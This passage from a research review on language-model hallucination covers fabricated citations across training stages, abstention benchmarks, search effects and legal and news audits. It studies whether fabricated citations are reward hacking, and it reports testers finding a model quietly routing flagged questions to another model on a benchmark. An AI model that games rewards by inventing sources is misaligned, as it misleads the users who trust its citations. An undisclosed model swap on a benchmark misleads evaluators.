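Amatya and colleagues contacted five groups of developers, but only FAITH's developers had replied when the paper appeared. They supplied the missing data for the retrieval stage and confirmed that its settings for Llama 3 were lost. No second replication of the five methods seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

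The closest parallel is a test of a different family of methods, which change how a model picks each word without changing its weights. Sun (2026), in *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, tested several of these on post-trained models. One learned method seemed to raise Llama 3 8B's TruthfulQA score by 7.5 points when its training data overlapped with the test. With separate training data and the full set of questions, it lowered the score by 2.0 points, which is within the noise. The choice of judge mattered here too. On the same 100 questions, one judge scored the method a point above ordinary decoding and another scored it 21 points below. Asking the model to reason first raised its score by 12 points.

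Some evidence also suggests that fact-checking rewards have a larger effect when training is longer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* trained all the weights of Qwen 2.5 models with a reward based on FActScore, and found that it consistently raised precision at the expense of recall. Chen, Asai and colleagues used VeriScore as the reward and cut the share of wrong claims in long answers by about a third. Both teams trained these models only as baselines for their own methods, so they had no reason to exaggerate the gains, but they too relied on automatic checkers to measure those gains.

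## Observations of released models and commercial products

Released models are trained for far longer than the small model Amatya and colleagues used, and commercial products often add search. Tests of these systems give a better idea of the errors people meet in practice, but it is hard to infer causes from them because developers change the data, model size, training and search system together from one release to the next. Some developers publish a model after each training stage, and some products let testers turn search on and off, which allows comparisons that come closer to isolating a cause.

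### Invented references at each stage of training

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared three open models at four stages: after pre-training, after supervised fine-tuning, after direct preference optimisation, and as finally released. The models were the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI built on Meta's Llama 3.1, and the institute's own 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2.

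Each of the 12 versions answered 900 questions on American federal cases, scientific papers and medical research, without search. A third of the questions were about well-known works, a third were about obscure but real ones, and a third had no correct citation. An answer counted as fabricated if it contained at least one fabricated citation. Naboulsi looked up every citation in scholarly and legal databases, then had a language model with web search review the unconfirmed ones.

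For questions about obscure but real works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the pre-trained models to 56.7% in the final releases. The table covers all the questions. The odds are the chance of a fabricated citation divided by the chance of none.

| Stage | Answers with any citation | Odds of a fabricated citation, relative to the pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|
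| Pre-trained | 15% | 1 |
| SFT | 61% | 10 |
| DPO | 80% | 17 |
| Final release | 80% | 17 |

Most of the rise occurred during supervised fine-tuning, which would fit the imitation argument if the example answers cited works the models did not know. The final stage did not add to it, but in the two Tülu models that stage was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, so these models provide no evidence about RLHF.

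The pre-trained models had low rates mainly because they seldom cited anything. A rough calculation from the published totals suggests that when they did cite, at least 30% of their answers contained a fabrication. Their low rates therefore did not reflect more reliable citation, and training partly changed how often a model offers a source. Naboulsi later added three more versions from other developers, and the estimated rise on obscure works was smaller, at 8.1% to 44.8%.

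Asking the trained versions for at least two citations raised the share of answers with a fabrication from 34% to 74%. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised it only to 45%, so length explains a minor part of the effect. In the three original pre-trained models, the citation request lowered the rate from 9% to under 1%, because they mostly stopped citing. But in the pre-trained Qwen 2.5 72B, one of the models added later, the rate rose from 48% to 72%, much as in a trained model, and Naboulsi could not explain why.

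Naboulsi tested whether training had rewarded the models for looking well sourced, which would be reward hacking. Before collecting any data, Naboulsi registered the prediction that, if it had, fabrication would rise fastest on real but obscure works, whose citations the model is unlikely to know. The prediction failed because fabrication rose about as fast on well-known works and, if anything, slightly faster when the three extra versions were included.

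Another experiment gives the idea some support. Naboulsi trained a simple scoring model that used only surface features, such as the number of citations and how plausible the author and journal names looked. It scored answers from the final version of OLMo 2 above those from the pre-trained version in 86% of pairs, but in only 52% when both answers had the same number of citations. The difference in scores therefore came mostly from the number of citations. Human raters who prefer answers that look supported might also favour answers with more citations.

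However, nobody used this scoring model to train anything. Another explanation is that trained models are better at following instructions, and a model that follows a request for sources when it has learned none will make them up. Naboulsi's data are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

The percentages are also approximate. In a check of 150 citations, the language model that reviewed them caught 78% of the invented ones, and 78% of those it flagged were invented. Only Naboulsi labelled the citations for this check. The reviewing model also became harsher partway through, though a test found no sign that this affected some training stages more than others. Such errors are too small to explain the gap between pre-trained and trained models, but the exact figure of 56.7% deserves little weight.

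### What current models know, and when they decline

The models in that comparison date from 2024, and frontier models now have far more factual knowledge. On AA-Omniscience, the test by Jackson and colleagues, the best accuracy in November 2025 was 39% and the best net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) was 4.8. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 led Artificial Analysis' accuracy ranking with 57%. As of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% correct and a net score of 67. The new version dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so these figures understate the progress.

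Fable 5.2, the most knowledgeable model, is not the most cautious. Judging from its two scores, it answered about 12% of the questions wrongly and declined, or only partly answered, about 9%, so it gave a wrong answer to more than half of the questions it did not get right. That share is lowest, at 4%, for two of Google's models, Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon. The lowest share in April was 17%. LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone, is third, at 8%.

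The developers' positions have also changed. When the benchmark appeared, Artificial Analysis (2025) attributed Anthropic's lead to a low rate of wrong answers, and OpenAI's and xAI's high positions to greater accuracy. A year later, Anthropic leads on accuracy and Google on caution. A developer's reputation from one generation of models is evidently a poor predictor of how its next generation will perform.

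With a penalty of 1 point for each wrong answer, Fable 5.2 beats the Gemini models. With a penalty of 3, it would score about 43 points per 100 questions, and a Gemini 4 model with a 4% error rate would beat it if it got about half the questions right. With a penalty of 9, Fable 5.2 would score about −29, and the Gemini model would need to get only about 5% right to beat it. These comparisons assume that neither model changes its behaviour when the penalty changes.

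The causes of the gains since 2025 are unclear. More correct answers could come from larger models, better training text or longer reasoning, which Calderon and colleagues found greatly reduces failures of recall. Greater knowledge alone is less likely to explain why wrong answers fell from 17% to 4% of the questions not answered correctly, because a model that knows more can still guess when it doesn't know. Training that rewards abstention, as in the trials of TruthRL and KnowRL, seems a more likely cause. But a change in instructions or reasoning might have the same effect, and leaderboard results don't show which of these caused the drop.

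Some scores may also combine the answers of two models. Fable 5.2's entry is labelled "default fallback". According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, testers found that the earlier Fable 5 passed some science questions to Claude Opus 4.8 after flagging them as related to biology or cybersecurity.

Grading can change too. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) moved some of its checks to a newer grading model, which changed most models' scores on its overall index by less than a point. Leaked questions seem to be a smaller worry, since scores on the public and private questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

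### What search changes

For short questions with a single answer, search removes most errors. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5 with reasoning and web search. About 3% of that benchmark's reference answers may be wrong, so scores have little room to rise. The paper introduces a harder test, HalluHard, with 950 opening questions on law, research papers, medical guidelines and coding.

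A language model playing the user asks two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the model under test has to cite a source for its factual claims. An automatic judge finds each source, reads the full text where it can, including PDFs, and checks whether the source supports the claim. Coding answers rarely have sources, so the judge looks for nonexistent software packages and functions instead, and fails the whole answer if it finds one.

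A claim fails if the source does not exist or does not support it. In one example, a model cited the correct paper for SimpleQA but wrote that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, whereas the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A true claim with the wrong source also fails, so the score mixes factuality with faithfulness to the cited source.

The table shows the percentage of failed claims, or of failed answers for coding, for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both with and without search.

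| Version | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| Same, with search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Same, with search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Comparing the same model with and without search gives the clearest evidence from commercial models that search helps. Search halved the average failure rate of Opus 4.5 and cut that of GPT-5.2 by more than a quarter. Each model did slightly worse with search in one field: the failure rate rose by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 in law and by 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 in coding. With about 1,500 legal claims and 600 coding answers per version, these increases could easily be chance, but search still brought no clear gain in either case.

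Search mostly eliminated one kind of failure. For the research questions, Fan and colleagues report how often the source itself was wrong. Subtracting this from the total gives the share of claims whose source was real but did not support them.

| Version, research questions | Source missing or wrong | Real source, claim unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% |
| Same, with search | 6.4% | 46.2% |
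| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% |
| Same, with search | 7.0% | 22.6% |

Nearly all of GPT-5.2's gain came from citing sources that exist, and it misdescribed real sources about as often as before. Fan and colleagues suggest that the models could find papers but not open the PDFs, so they filled in the details themselves. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus 4.5 relied more on encyclopedic pages, which are easier to read and summarise. Some of Opus 4.5's advantage may therefore come from choosing easier sources, which would not help a user who needs the details of a study.

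Reasoning before answering had mixed effects. On the legal questions, GPT-5.2 failed on 46% of claims without reasoning, 29% with a little, 34% with a medium amount and 26% with the most. DeepSeek's reasoning and non-reasoning models had similar failure rates, averaging 77% and 76%. More reasoning also led GPT-5.2 to cite more sources and make more claims, which gave it more chances to be wrong.

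In the long conversations, failure rates rose in later turns in the fields that need citations, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. The models apparently used their own earlier mistakes as evidence. Single-question tests do not reveal this problem. In coding, the failure rate fell as the follow-up questions became narrower.

On a separate set of 350 short questions, the models declined to answer more often when the paper or artwork was made up than when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work appears in the training text just enough to prompt a guess.

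The automatic judge's decisions about whether a source supported a claim matched people's 88% of the time, while the two people agreed with each other 93% of the time. That makes the judge reliable enough to measure differences as large as those between the versions with and without search. Both models date from late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones, so the failure rates are probably out of date.

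A model's "hallucination rate" means little without a description of the test, because the rate can vary greatly with the questions, even for models of the same generation. Fan and colleagues cite an error rate of around 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact, which asks for long answers on well-documented subjects. On HalluHard, also without search, GPT-5 with reasoning failed on 65% of claims.

*Enterprise AI Hallucinations Now Have Layered Controls* (Blake, 2026) reports that factual errors in OpenAI's internal tests fell from 53.6% to 16.7% with GPT-6.1 Terra, released in October 2026, when the model used little reasoning. Developers often fill such tests with prompts that earlier models got wrong, and ordinary questions may be much easier, so the result does not support Blake's view that companies should expect an error rate of at least 16.7% in practice. The size of the fall is more informative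 than the level, but any of the changes between the two releases could have caused it.

Blake also cites a study by First Page Sage in which telling a chatbot to flag uncertainty cut hallucinations by 26.9%, and combining web search with longer reasoning reduced the rate to 8.6%. Both measures plausibly reduce hallucinations, but without the questions and the starting rate, readers cannot tell from the second figure how much search contributed.

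Developers also have an interest in the results. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google created the FACTS benchmark and that a Google model came first on it. Google kept some of the questions private and let other developers submit models, which reduces the risk of bias but does not remove it.

### Legal research tools

Companies that sell legal research tools have a strong reason to prevent errors, and the tools search a database of cases before answering. Magesh and colleagues found that such tools still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2025, cited by Naboulsi).

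HalluHard took most of its legal questions from the same study. With web search, Opus 4.5 failed on 33% of its legal claims and GPT-5.2 on 36%. These rates do not show whether newer general models are better than the older legal tools, because HalluHard counts single claims, requires a source for each and continues the conversation for three turns. Both studies found a substantial number of errors in legal answers even with search.

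Neither result shows how much retrieval improved the legal tools. Each product combines a language model, a database, a search method and hidden instructions, and customers usually cannot replace one of these while keeping the others. To measure this, a tester would need the same product with the database switched off, as Fan and colleagues had for web search.

Some newer tests treat a serious hallucination as a failure of the whole task. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of a legal benchmark by the company Harvey, with 120 private tasks across 24 areas of practice. It checks each piece of work against the documents supplied and gives no credit if it finds a material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. This standard is sensible for a document that a lawyer might file in court, where one invented precedent can outweigh many correct ones. But the check measures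 only faithfulness to those supplied documents, not factuality.

### News and public information

According to Voronoi, the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45% of the cases it tested across languages and regions. Each case is a whole answer, which can contain many claims, so the figure does not measure the share of claims that were false.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has since begun a more detailed audit. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), fact-checkers and data scientists asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. The team graded the answers by hand on accuracy, use of sources, how current the information was, consistency and balance.

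The 45% figure may make the results look worse than they were. The chatbots answered many of the questions reliably, and none repeated the central falsehood behind any of the more sensitive questions. Most of the remaining errors were of kinds that standard factuality tests handle badly.

Chatbots sometimes gave an old figure or policy as if it were current, which can mislead people about their rights or benefits. In principle, search should correct this, but a chatbot may not search, may find an outdated page, or may fail to use a current one. Outside auditors cannot tell which of these happened, although each needs a different fix.

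Several chatbots also made errors of scope. The United Kingdom's four nations have different rules on many subjects, and the chatbots presented a rule from one nation as though it applied in all of them. A checker that splits an answer into atomic claims could easily miss this, because a search would find an official page that appears to support the claim. The error is a missing qualification, and factual precision measures only what an answer includes.

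Full Fact also found that some chatbots changed their answers from one day to the next, and that one abandoned a coherent answer altogether. In most benchmarks, a model answers each question once, which gives a fair average over thousands of questions but is little guide to whether a particular user will get the right answer on a given day. Repeating questions reveals this variation, but it takes so much work that the audit covered only 22, most of them about British public life.

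Even the audits of finished products use questions that the testers chose. Users may ask easier questions, or ones with false premises or missing details, and they may not notice when an answer is wrong.
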